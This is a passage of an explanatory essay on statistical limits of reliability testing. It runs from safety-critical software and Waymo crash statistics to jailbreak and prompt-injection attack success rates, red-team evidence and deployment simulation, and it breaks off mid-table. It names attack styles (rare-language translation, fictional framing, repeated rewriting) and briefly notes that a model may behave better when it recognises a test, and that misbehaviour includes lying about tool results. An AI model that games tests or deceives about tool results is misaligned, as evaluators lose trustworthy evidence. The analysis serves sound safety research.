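Butler and Finelli, two NASA engineers, reached the same conclusion in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* by calculating how long testers would wait for a single failure. A system with a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ on a ten-hour flight has a mean time to failure of 10¹⁰ hours. Testers running one copy would wait 1.14 million years on average for the first failure. With 10,000 copies they would wait 114 years, and one failure would still give only a rough estimate of the rate.

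### Other kinds of evidence

Engineers hoped to get around these numbers by using more than a count of failure-free hours. Reliability growth models, for example, predict how reliable a program has become from how the gaps between failures lengthen as programmers fix bugs. But frequent bugs show up first, so later bugs take longer to find, and fixing them improves the program less. In a command-and-control system that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, total test time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th and 130th failures, while the estimated mean time to failure grew less than fourfold. They also cite data on large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused errors only about once in 5,000 years of running.

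One program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 over its first six bugs. Butler and Finelli calculated that, if this trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the aviation target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

Redundancy looks more promising, but its benefit depends on whether failures are independent. Suppose three teams each write a version of a program, the system follows the majority, and each version fails on one run in a million. If the failures are independent, two versions fail together on about three runs in a trillion. At one run per second, that is about 10⁻⁸ failures per hour. *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* (Butler and Finelli, 1991) points out that without independence, the hourly rate could be anywhere from zero to about 10⁻².

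John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more shared failures than they would have if the versions failed independently. Some inputs are hard, so when one version fails on an input, another is more likely to fail on it too. An AI model and the model that monitors it could fail on the same inputs for the same reason. It is also hard to test whether failures are independent when they are rare. If three versions each fail at a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour and their failures are independent, shared failures should occur at a rate of around 10⁻¹⁰ per hour. Even if the true rate were 10⁻⁷ per hour, a thousand times higher, a century of testing would probably not produce a shared failure.

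A developer's good record provides only limited evidence that its next system will be ultra-reliable. If a development method has produced n ultra-reliable systems in n attempts, an observer who started with no view of the method should put the chance that the next attempt succeeds at (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten successes out of ten leave a 1 in 12 chance that the new system falls short. Mathematical proofs can rule out whole classes of bug, but they apply to a formal description of the program and its surroundings, which may be wrong. Littlewood and Strigini thought that combining all these sources of evidence would support claims of somewhat higher reliability, but not ultra-high reliability. They preferred designs that require less reliability from the software. Under British nuclear guidance at the time, assessors could never assume a pfd below 10⁻⁴ for safety-critical software, so plants had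 to have separate protection as well.

In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) judged that the basic message of their 1993 paper still held. They denied having set any universal limit, such as the 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵ that others often attributed to them. What testers can show depends on the system, the evidence and the budget. Faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, and the main doubt now concerned the test equipment and the grader, which they call the "oracle".

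### What the bounds assume about AI models

AI developers are in a similar position. A thousand copies of a model, each completing one test a second, could finish the 3 billion tests in the last row of the table in about five weeks. But the bound of 3/n holds only if the tests are independent, the inputs represent real use, the testers notice every failure and the system stays the same.

Littlewood and Wright found independence plausible for the reactor because emergencies are rare and the software restarts between them with no memory of the last one. AI agents that read each other's messages have no such separation. A thousand rewordings of one prompt also provide far less evidence than a thousand separate tests.

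The reactor's owners also had a simulator that both sides trusted. Nobody has a comparable simulator for everything people might ask a general-purpose model to do. A model may also behave better when it recognises a test, as Claude Fable 5.2 did.

Missed failures weaken the bound. If a grader detects a fraction s of failures, n tests with no detected failures limit p × s to 3/n, so the bound on the failure rate p is 3/(n × s). With a grader that catches a fifth of failures, testers need five times as many tests to reach the same bound. If the grader cannot detect some kind of failure, no number of tests will limit the rate of that kind.

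Frequent updates may be the hardest problem. A service that handles 10 million conversations a day and replaces its model every 60 days runs 600 million conversations on each version. If all of them were free of failures, and somebody had checked every one, the operator could claim a failure probability below 5 × 10⁻⁹ per conversation, but only on the day it retired the model. To apply the result to the next version, the operator would need some reason beyond the old conversations to think that the new version is at least as good.

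### Driverless cars

Driverless cars are the best available test of this theory, because their makers count both miles and crashes. In 2016, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a study for the research organisation RAND, asked how far such cars would have to drive to show that they kill no more people than human drivers do. Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles. Treating each mile as one demand,

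n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles without a death.

A test fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour, would need about 12.5 years without a death to show that its death rate is low. Measuring a similar death rate to within 20% would take the same fleet about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years. Injuries are more common, so testing for them would take only a few million miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not show that the cars were safe enough in terms of deaths before they went on sale.

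Waymo, which runs the largest driverless taxi service in the United States, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, nearly all of them after it opened to the public. In 2020, when its public service began in Phoenix, it drove only 74,000 driverless miles there. Even with no injury crashes in those miles, Waymo could have concluded only that its injury crash rate was below about 40 per million miles, some 20 times the human benchmark it now uses there. Littlewood and Strigini had predicted that strong evidence would arrive only after a great deal of real use.

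The counts below follow from Waymo's published differences and percentages.

| Type of crash | Waymo | Human drivers, same distance | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% fewer |

Chance cannot explain a gap between 183 and 1,024. The human figure is less certain because it is an estimate, not a count of observed crashes. Waymo bases it on police records and traffic data from the counties where it operates, leaving out freeways and giving more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. For injuries, Waymo also adjusts for the 32% of crashes that people don't report to the police. If that means dividing the police count by 0.68, leaving out the adjustment would shrink the difference from 82% to about 74%. The difference is also 82% in the airbag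 comparison, which has no such adjustment.

Human and Waymo crash rates must also be in the same units to be compared. American police recorded 5.9 million crashes in 2022, involving 10.5 million vehicles. That is 1.9 crashes, or 3.3 crashed vehicles, per million miles. Waymo counts how many of its own vehicles are in crashes, so its rate should be compared with the 3.3. Using the 1.9 would make Waymo look almost twice as bad relative to human drivers.

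*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), makes a different comparison. The researchers read the reports of 736 crashes involving driverless technology and kept the 22% that they judged a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these crashes in about 50 million miles, 68% fewer per mile than human drivers, according to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*. For injury crashes, Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) reports a difference of 81%, very close to Waymo's own figure.

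The two analyses disagree about which city shows the larger advantage for Waymo. IIHS found 76% fewer police-reportable crashes in Phoenix and 35% fewer in San Francisco, while Waymo's injury figures show reductions of 71% in Phoenix and 90% in San Francisco. The studies cover different years and kinds of crash, so both could be right. But most of the difference between Waymo's two city results comes from its human benchmarks, which are 1.95 per million miles in Phoenix and 6.71 in San Francisco. Waymo's own injury rates in the two cities are similar, at 0.56 and 0.67 per million miles.

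### What the record says about deaths

Waymo's total is almost exactly the distance that Kalra and Paddock calculated, but it doesn't show whether Waymo's death rate is below the national rate. Waymo publishes no separate result for deaths because it considers its mileage too small for a statistically significant one. If nobody had died, the 95% upper bound would be 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, just above the national rate of 1.09. One death would raise the bound to 1.75. Even a fleet with 82% fewer deaths than the national rate would have about a 41% chance of at least one death in that distance.

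The national rate is also a poor comparison. It includes freeways, country roads and motorcyclists, while Waymo's figures come from surface streets in five urban areas with little snow. Waymo advises against national comparisons.

Serious crashes give stronger, though indirect, evidence about deaths. Waymo had three, against an expected 58 for human drivers, which implies a reduction of between 85% and 99% if the human figure is exact. For Waymo's fatal crashes to be as frequent as those of human drivers, its serious crashes would have to be about 19 times as likely as theirs to kill someone. That seems improbable for cars that keep to the speed limit, but it is an inference from how crashes cause deaths, not a count of deaths. The count of three could also be too low, because Waymo leaves a crash out of this category when it can't get the police report.

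All these figures pool many versions of the software. Waymo defends the practice because splitting the miles would leave too few in each group, and researchers have long pooled data on different makers' emergency braking systems. Pooled figures measure how the service as a whole has performed, but they are much weaker evidence about the software now on the road. If the latest version had driven 10 million miles without a death, the rule of three would rule out only death rates above 30 per 100 million miles, about 27 times the national rate.

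A safety recall means that the maker has found a defect in software that had already driven many of the pooled miles. Those miles, and any crashes the defect caused, still count towards the service's past record. Using them as evidence about the repaired version requires assuming that the fix worked and broke nothing else, as with the reactor test after a repair. Waymo says that it decides whether to release each new version using a separate safety case, which includes tests of that version.

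### Failure per scenario instead of per mile

Most miles are uneventful, so testing by the mile is inefficient. In *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025) propose measuring the probability of failure per scenario (pfs) instead. A scenario is a short sequence of events on the road, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked van.

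The formula is the same as for the pfd, with types of scenario in place of single inputs, and it can greatly reduce the testing needed. Suppose one dangerous type makes up 1 in 100,000 real scenarios. About 3,000 failure-free tests of that type would limit its contribution to the pfs to 10⁻⁸, whereas random driving would require 300 million failure-free scenarios for the same limit. This saving depends on knowing how common the type is, and every other type still needs a separate limit.

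Zhao and colleagues also compare how well the two approaches find faults, and neither is always better. Suppose there are 100 types of scenario, 10,000 tests in total, and a fault that causes a failure in 1% of cases of one type. Spreading the tests evenly puts 100 on each type, which gives a 63% chance of finding the fault. If that type makes up 1 in 10,000 real scenarios, random driving has only a 1% chance of finding the fault. If it makes up 1 in 10, random driving is almost certain to find the fault, which then causes 1,000 times as many failures on the road as in the rarer case.

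Developers run most of their dangerous scenarios in simulation, so the results depend on the simulator's accuracy. Zhao and colleagues suggest checking that its failure rate is within a set tolerance of the rate on real roads, then running many more simulated tests and widening the resulting range by that tolerance. In their worked example, cars have 17 near misses in 500 road scenarios, and the tolerance is 2 percentage points. After 50,000 simulated scenarios, the estimated near-miss rate is between 0.7% and 5.0%, with 90% confidence. The 500 road scenarios alone give 1.8% to 5.0% with 95% confidence, so the simulations have not narrowed the range. A more accurate simulator would allow a smaller tolerance. But for a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, the tolerance would have to be well under 0.1 percentage points, and checking that would take thousands of real scenarios.

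## What attack success rates and clean red-team results show

Some of the demands on AI models come from people who want them to fail, unlike the demands on Waymo's cars or the reactor software. Developers therefore use red teaming, in which testers act as attackers. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to do something it would normally refuse. A prompt injection is an instruction that an attacker hides in a web page, email or file for an AI agent to read while it works for someone else. Red teams usually report either an attack success rate (ASR) or a clean result, which means that no attempt produced the forbidden output.

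### Attack success rates depend on more than the model

An attack success rate (ASR) applies to a specific combination of model, attack procedure, prompts, grader and number of attempts, and can change if any of these changes.

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tried eight attacks on three small open-weight models, using the same 50 harmful requests and three automated graders. One attack translated the requests into languages that are rare online. Its attack success rate was 96.0% with a grader that counted any response without a stock refusal phrase as a success, and 2.7% with a grader that checked whether the response was specific and convincing. On one of the models, 31 of the 50 final responses were only translations of the request back into English.

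A simple correction for strictness would not reconcile the graders, because two of them ranked the same attacks in opposite order. A third grader, a trained classifier, put the success rate at 62.7% for the translation attack and 0% for an attack that used fictional stories. The grader that had put translation at 2.7% put the fictional stories at 37.3%. Nguyen and colleagues had no independent labels to show which grader was right.

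The number of attempts also matters. On one model, an attack that kept rewriting the request succeeded on 64% of requests, against 32% for the fictional stories. But the rewriting attack could use up to 25 responses per request, while the fictional stories got one. When each could use at most five, rewriting fell to 16% and the fictional stories rose to 66%. The researchers had also cut the rewriting attack from five parallel searches to one, so the limit on responses may not explain the whole reversal.

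### When two rates are comparable

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) sets two conditions for comparing attack success rates (ASRs). First, the two rates must estimate quantities that are worth comparing (conceptual coherence). Comparing two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on an old one would fail this condition. Second, the prompts and the grader must measure those quantities accurately (measurement validity).

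In one published comparison, a method that varied how the model samples its words had an attack success rate of 89%, and an older attack had 31%. The first method generated 392 responses per request and succeeded if the most harmful-looking one passed the grader, while the older attack generated only one response per request. A request with a 1% chance of success per response would have about a 98% chance of at least one success in 392 independent tries.

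Chouldechova and colleagues also sent harmful requests without a jailbreak to Llama 2, an older open-weight model, 50 times each. With the randomness of the model's output set very high, 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. An earlier study that allowed about 50 tries reported 88% for the best of 17 jailbreaks on the same model, and less than 60% for most of the others. The two studies used different graders, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that much of a jailbreak's apparent success can come from the number of tries.

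Some test prompts are not harmful. The same earlier study had 160 prompts that were supposed to violate AI companies' policies, including one that asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that only one of the study's ten prompts about political activities clearly broke OpenAI's policy. A model that answers the other nine isn't necessarily unsafe.

A grader whose error rates differ between models, as in Fiedler's comparisons, can also make equally safe models look different. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two models each truly fail on 50% of prompts and the grader is 80% accurate on both, but it has 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity on one model, and 76% and 84% on the other. The expected ASRs are then 60% and 46%. In a real case, a rule-based grader gave one jailbreak an ASR of 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude Sonnet, two older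 Anthropic models. A grader based on ChatGPT gave 64% and 36%, reversing the order. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore recommend publishing the grader's error rates separately for each model and attack.

Red teaming is still useful for finding weaknesses, because one confirmed jailbreak proves that a weakness exists, even if nobody can say how often attackers would find it.

### Persistent attackers

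If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^K. With a 1% chance on every request, an attacker who tries the same request 100 times succeeds at least once 63% of the time. If attacks instead always succeed on 1% of requests and never on the rest, the attack success rate for single attempts is also 1%, but it stays at 1% after 100 attempts because repeating a request doesn't change the outcome.

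Most models probably fall in between. If attempts on the same request are independent but some requests are easier than others, the ASR after K attempts lies between p, the average rate for one attempt, and 1 − (1 − p)^K. To find out where in that range a model falls, testers have to try each request many times.

On a Gray Swan test of prompt injection, Claude Opus 4.5 failed 4.7% of the time after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63% after 100, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. If every attempt had the same 4.7% chance of success, the rates would have been 38% after ten and 99% after 100. The measured rate is close to this after ten attempts but far below it after 100, so some cases must have been much harder to break than the average suggests. The ranking of attacks can also change with more attempts. In *Statistical Estimation of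 Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that one attack had a lower success rate than another on the first attempt but had overtaken it by the fifteenth.

The setting can matter more than the number of attempts. VentureBeat reports that a prompt injection attack on Claude Opus 4.6 never succeeded in 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the success rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. Safeguards reduced the 200-attempt rate to 57.1%.

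To estimate a harm rate from an ASR, an assessor must also know how many people attack the system, what they ask for, how many attempts they get before the operator stops them, and what they can do with the output. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports ASRs of about 0.05% for direct attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol and 3.77% for instructions hidden in material the agent reads. It points out that neither figure is the probability of a breach in production. The direct attacks came from OpenAI's own automated attacker, and human attackers may use other methods.

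### What a clean result is worth

Claude Opus 5 had no failures in 129 browser test scenarios for prompt injection, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. If the scenarios were independent draws from the attacks the model will face, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate would be 2.3%. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) instead asks how much a clean result should change someone's belief that a model is unsafe.

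Kaur compares two hypotheses. If the model is unsafe, it gives a harmful output on a share p_u of the test prompts. If it is acceptably safe, it does so on a smaller share, p_s. An unsafe model gets through n independent prompts without a failure with probability (1 − p_u)^n, and a safe one with probability (1 − p_s)^n. The likelihood ratio of a clean result is therefore

Λ₀ = [(1 − p_u)/(1 − p_s)]^n.

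As with an alarm from a monitor, the odds after the test are the odds before it multiplied by this ratio, so a ratio of 0.1 cuts the odds that the model is unsafe tenfold. The number of clean prompts needed to reach a chosen ratio τ is

n = ln τ / ln[(1 − p_u)/(1 − p_s)], or about −ln τ / (p_u − p_s) when both rates are small.

In most of Kaur's examples, the safe model fails half as often as the unsafe one. If the unsafe model fails on 1% of prompts and the safe one on 0.5%, each clean prompt multiplies the odds that the tested model is unsafe by 0.99/0.995, so 458 clean prompts cut those odds tenfold. If the rates are 0.01% and 0.005%, the same reduction takes 46,049 clean prompts.

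| Reduction in the odds that the model is unsafe | Unsafe rate 10⁻² | 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| 10 times | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| 100 times | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

These numbers depend on the assumed failure rate of the safe model as well as that of the unsafe one. If a safe model never failed, 230 clean prompts would shift the odds tenfold against an unsafe rate of 1%. If it failed 0.9% of the time, the same shift would take about 2,300. The Opus 5 result is stronger evidence against a 10% failure rate than against a 1% rate. If the scenarios were independent, 129 clean ones would cut the odds of a 10% rate, compared with 5%, by a factor of more than 1,000, but would only roughly halve the odds of a 1% rate compared with 0.5%.

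Kaur also calculates the rarest harm that a benchmark of limited size can provide useful evidence about. With at most 100,000 independent prompts, a clean result cannot even halve the odds if the unsafe rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000. Kaur doesn't claim that any particular harm, such as help with biological weapons, is that rare, because nobody has good data on such rates. The limit of 100,000 is also an assumption. Developers can run more prompts than that, but writing that many independent ones is much harder. Kaur leaves open whether testers who adapt their attacks could find rare failures with far fewer trials.

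### When one failure outweighs a clean result

The probability of exactly one failure in n prompts is n × p × (1 − p)^(n − 1), so the likelihood ratio for one failure is

Λ₁ = (p_u/p_s) × [(1 − p_u)/(1 − p_s)]^(n − 1).

AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. Suppose the unsafe rate is 0.1% and the safe rate is half that. A clean run then gives a ratio of 0.77, which cuts the odds that the model is unsafe by a factor of 1.3. One failure gives a ratio of 1.54, so it is the stronger evidence. The two results carry equal weight when the unsafe rate is about

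ln(p_u/p_s) / [2n(1 − p_s/p_u)],

or 0.13% in this case. Above that rate, the clean run is stronger evidence than one failure.

When the unsafe rate is above about 0.27%, a single failure counts in the model's favor, as a clean run does. At an unsafe rate of 1%, an unsafe model would be expected to fail about five times and a safe one between two and three times, so only one failure suggests that the model is safe. It cuts the odds that the model is unsafe about sevenfold, while a clean run cuts them fourteenfold. The unsafe rate must therefore be between 0.13% and 0.27% for a single failure to count against the model but be weaker evidence than a clean run.

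For much rarer harms, a clean run on 520 prompts is almost no evidence that a model is safe. One failure raises the odds that it is unsafe only about twofold, because the unsafe model in this comparison fails just twice as often as the safe one.

A failure gives far more evidence than a clean run about whether the model can produce the harmful output at all. If testers reproduce the output with a procedure that would give a false positive only 1% of the time, the likelihood ratio is 100. Kaur warns against comparing that 100 with the 0.77 from a clean run, because the two figures apply to different questions.

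### Attacks that distinguish safe models from unsafe ones

The same formula works for any attack procedure, including attacks by human experts. Let q₁ be the probability that the procedure gets a harmful output from an unsafe model, and q₀ the probability that it gets one from a safe model. After n independent clean trials, the likelihood ratio is [(1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀)]^n. Kaur uses invented rates to show how much the second probability matters:

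| Success on an unsafe model (q₁) | Success on a safe model (q₀) | Reduction in the odds after one clean trial |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 9 times |
| 90% | 85% | 1.5 times |
| 90% | 90% | None |

All three procedures have the same attack success rate on unsafe models. One clean trial of the procedure in the top row provides as much evidence that a model is safe as about 4,400 clean benchmark prompts, if unsafe models fail on 0.1% of prompts and safe models on 0.05%. The procedure in the bottom row succeeds as often on safe models as on unsafe ones, so its failure to break a new model is no evidence that the model is safe.

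To estimate q₁, testers need a positive control, a reference model already known to have the dangerous capability. If the red team can't get the harmful output from the reference model, its failure on the new model means little. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their attacks succeed on them. The estimate will be too high if the new model, unlike the reference model, behaves better when it recognises a test.

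Estimating q₀ is harder because testers need a model they know is acceptably safe. If they can set only an upper limit on q₀, using that limit in the formula gives a cautious estimate of the evidence.

Testers also have to decide what counts as one trial. An expert who sends a hundred messages, each based on the reply to the last, has run one trial. A second trial must start afresh, with a different expert or random seed and no shared information. By this rule, the number of trials in Gray Swan's November competition was much closer to 4,508, the number of participants, than to 5.7 million, the number of messages. Kaur thinks a developer would be most likely to misuse the method in its own favor by counting messages as trials.

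### How much evidence is enough

The required likelihood ratio follows from the costs of the two possible mistakes. Let L be the cost of releasing an unsafe model divided by the cost of delaying a safe one. Releasing the model is the better choice if

P(unsafe | results) × L ≤ P(safe | results).

The odds that the model is unsafe must therefore be at most 1/L after the test. If they were O₀ before it, the clean result must have a likelihood ratio no higher than

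τ = 1/(L × O₀).

Suppose a regulator considers an unsafe release 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay and starts with even odds. Release is then justified only if the ratio is 0.01 or lower. Reaching that ratio requires 915 clean prompts if the unsafe rate is 1%, and 92,097 if it is 10⁻⁴.

The starting odds matter as much as the costs. If the regulator starts at odds of 1 to 10 that the model is unsafe, a ratio of 0.1 is enough, which takes 458 prompts at a rate of 1%. At 1 to 100, the rule allows release without any test. A confident developer and a doubtful regulator could therefore agree on the test results and the costs but disagree about whether to release the model.

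### Prompts that resemble each other

To correct for rewordings of the same prompt, testers usually divide the number of prompts by the design effect. If each group of similar prompts has m members and the correlation between results within a group is ρ, then

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ.

With 25 prompts per group and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 3.4, so 520 prompts provide about as much information as 153 independent ones. With a correlation of 1, each group provides only as much information as one prompt. The correction is approximate, and Kaur advises against using the reduced prompt count in an exact confidence interval. A statistical model that includes the correlation directly is better.

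A model's measured failure rate can depend on whether prompts or responses are counted, as in Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2, which Kaur analyses. Graders judged a response more harmful than a standard refusal for 4 of 328 prompts, or 1.2% (95% confidence interval 0.33% to 3.09%). But Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in all. Users receive responses, so the rate per response matters more to them, but Kaur could not work it out from the card. If one bad response was enough to flag a prompt, there could have been 4 to 20 bad responses, or 0.24% to 1.2%. For one flagged prompt, about half of the responses were bad, so responses to the same prompt were probably not independent.

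### Eight test suites

Kaur compares the sizes of eight public test suites with the sizes needed for different claims. An unsafe model with a failure rate of 1% would have only a 0.5% chance of passing all 520 AdvBench prompts. At a failure rate of 0.1%, the chance would be 59%, and the model would still have a 12% chance of passing all 2,100 prompts in the largest suite.

Comparing two models takes more prompts than setting an upper bound for one. Power is the probability that a test detects a real difference of a given size. For a one-sided test at the 5% significance level with 80% power, the number of prompts for each model is approximately

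n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × [p_u(1 − p_u) + p_s(1 − p_s)] / (p_u − p_s)².

Detecting a drop in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5% takes about 3,679 prompts per model. None of the eight suites is that large:

| Suite | Prompts | Power to detect a drop from 1% to 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 250 | 14.9% |
| HarmBench | 400 | 18.7% |
| AdvBench | 520 | 22.6% |
| SafetyBench | 2,100 | 59.3% |

A developer that halved its model's failure rate from 1% to 0.5% would therefore usually be unable to show the improvement on any of the first three. Detecting a drop from 0.01% to 0.005% would take about 371,000 prompts per model, according to the formula. At a failure rate of 8%, half of the suites have enough power to detect a halving.

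Only the number of prompts differs between suites in these calculations. Kaur assumes the failure rates, because developers publish few estimates, and treats the prompts as independent. XSTest checks whether models refuse harmless requests, and SafetyBench consists of multiple-choice questions, so neither directly measures how often a model produces harmful text. The comparison shows what tests of these sizes can detect and doesn't rank the suites by quality.

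### What developers should report

Kaur proposes a reporting template for each category of harm. Its main fields are:

| Subject | What to report |
|---|---|
| Test | The harm, who might cause it and how, the attack procedure and what counts as one trial |
| Counts | The exact numbers of trials and failures in the same unit, the responses per prompt and the correlation within groups |
| Statistics | The upper confidence bound with and without the correlation, and the power to detect a difference chosen in advance |
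| Evidence | q₁ and the positive control, q₀ or a limit on it, the likelihood ratio, and the threshold with its costs and starting odds |
| Coverage | The similarity to real use, and the results on reworded prompts and new kinds of attack |
| Claim | The strongest claim that the test supports, and whether the harm may be too rare for any feasible benchmark |

In nine documents that AI developers published between 2023 and 2025, Kaur found only one rate of harmful outputs reported with exact numbers of failures and trials. None of the documents gave the correlation between results.

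In the summary of its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic says it found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak. To judge how reassuring this is, a reader would need to know how many independent campaigns the testers ran and how often they find such a jailbreak when one exists.

Even a complete report would not show whether the test prompts resemble real use. Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real user queries from a public collection of chats. The benchmark prompts had an average similarity of 0.18 to each other and 0.057 to the real queries on a word-based measure. A measure based on a neural network gave almost the same result.

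The chats came from ordinary users, so benchmark prompts that imitate attackers should look different. Those prompts may still resemble what real attackers send. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with, and considers building one more urgent than making the benchmarks bigger.

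## Making test inputs represent real use

The gap that Kaur measured between benchmark prompts and real queries matters because a model may fail at different rates on the two. Without some assumption about how those rates are related, finding no failures on one set of inputs puts no limit on how often the model fails on another.

### Clean tests of the wrong inputs

Suppose nine in ten requests to an assistant are short questions, and the rest ask it to work through a long document. Testers run 3 million short questions without a failure, so they can put the failure rate on short questions below 1 in a million with 95% confidence. A model that never fails and a model that fails on every long document but no short questions would both give this result, even if the testers ran another 30 million short questions. In real use, the first model would have a probability of failure on demand (pfd)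 of zero, and the second would have a pfd of 10%.

To carry the limit over to real use, the assessor needs a linking assumption, a claim about how the tests relate to what the system will meet. One such assumption concerns frequencies. Write q(x) for the probability of input x in the tests and p(x) for its probability in real use. If no input is more than w times as common in real use as in the tests, then

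pfd = Σ p(x) · f(x) ≤ w × Σ q(x) · f(x).

Multiplying the upper bound from the tests by w therefore gives an upper bound for real use. If 1 in 10,000 test requests had involved a long document, w would be 1,000, and the bound of 1 in a million would become 1 in 1,000. Counting the long documents gives the same answer. The 3 million tests would include about 300 of them, enough to put the failure rate on long documents below 1%. Since long documents make up a tenth of real requests, failures on them would affect fewer than 1 in 1,000 real requests. If the tests include no long documents, w is infinite and the tests give no upper bound for real use.

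### Weighting each type by its real frequency

When the tests cover every type of request but in the wrong proportions, there is a simple remedy. Testers weight the failure rate within each type, fᵢ, by that type's share of real use, sᵢ, as Yu and colleagues did for harmful requests:

pfd = Σ sᵢ · fᵢ, summed over all types.

In this invented example, one model takes a benchmark with equal numbers of three types of request and then goes into two different services.

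| Type of request | Failure rate | Share of benchmark | Share in chat app | Share in coding service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday questions | 0.01% | 33.3% | 95% | 10% |
| Medical questions | 0.2% | 33.3% | 4.9% | 0% |
| Tasks that change files | 5% | 33.3% | 0.1% | 90% |
| **Overall failure rate** | | **1.74%** | **0.024%** | **4.5%** |

The benchmark overstates the chat app's failure rate about 70-fold and understates the coding service's by a factor of 2.6.

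Weighting also changes where testers should spend their effort. If they run nᵢ independent tests of each type, the variance of the weighted estimate is

variance = Σ sᵢ² · fᵢ(1 − fᵢ)/nᵢ.

With 10,000 tests of each type, the standard error for the chat app is about 0.01 percentage points, which is large next to an estimate of 0.024%. Everyday questions fail least often, but they account for nearly all of this error because they make up 95% of the app's use. More tests of the file tasks would hardly improve the chat app's estimate, but they would greatly improve the coding service's.

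Reweighting works only if requests of a given type are as hard in the tests as in real use. A medical question that a doctor wrote for a benchmark may be much clearer than one from a frightened parent, and changing the weight on "medical questions" won't correct for this difference.

Weighting also can't help with a type of request that nobody tested, because there is no failure rate to weight. If untested types make up a share u of real use, the pfd could lie anywhere between the weighted sum for the tested types and that sum plus u. If nobody had tested the file tasks, which are one in a thousand requests, the chat app's pfd could be anywhere from 0.019% to 0.119%. The upper end would be about six times the lower, however many everyday questions the testers ran. If nobody has thought of a type, its share of use is unknown too.

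### Sampling from real use

Statistical testing has long given software engineers a way to avoid listing types of use. *Guidelines for Statistical Testing* (Strigini and Littlewood, 1997), written for suppliers of the European Space Agency, describes the method. A random process generates test cases with, as nearly as possible, the probabilities they would have in actual use. A type that makes up 1% of use then makes up about 1% of the tests, even if nobody has noticed that it exists. The guidelines describe this as the only kind of testing that directly supports reliability estimates. It also tends to find first the faults that cause the most failures.

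The hard part is generating the inputs. Strigini and Littlewood cover methods such as simulating the physical system around the software and sampling directly from the real process, and they treat input from human users as a separate problem. Almost everything a chatbot receives comes from human users. Its developer can't simulate them the way the reactor's owners simulated emergencies, but has records of what millions of people typed to the previous model.

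### Deployment simulation

OpenAI has built a testing method on those records. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how it works:

1. The researchers draw user messages at random from recent conversations with a model already in service. They keep each conversation up to that message and delete everything after it.
2. The new model writes the next reply.
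3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. The researchers fix a grader prompt for each category of misbehaviour. The share of replies that the grader flags is the forecast.
5. After release, they run the same graders on the new model's real conversations and compare the results with the forecast.

The forecast and the later measurement both rely on the same grader, so comparing them will not reveal a constant error in the grader, and they could match exactly even if both were wrong.

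Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 with four reasoning models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. They tracked 20 categories, from sexual content to lying about tool results. For GPT-5.4, they improved the method and revised their forecasts after the model's release but before looking at the outcomes. They made the forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 retrospectively.

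### How good the forecasts were

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) compares 60 forecast rates with the rates in real conversations and reports a median error of a factor of 1.5. Most of the forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the actual rate. The correlation between forecast and actual rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale.

That correlation is less impressive than it sounds, because some misbehaviours are more than 100 times as common as others, and any method that can tell the common ones from the rare ones will produce a high correlation. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and about 0.87 for assuming that GPT-5.2's rates would continue.

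These are some of the GPT-5.4 results, per 100,000 replies:

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2's actual rate | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4's actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
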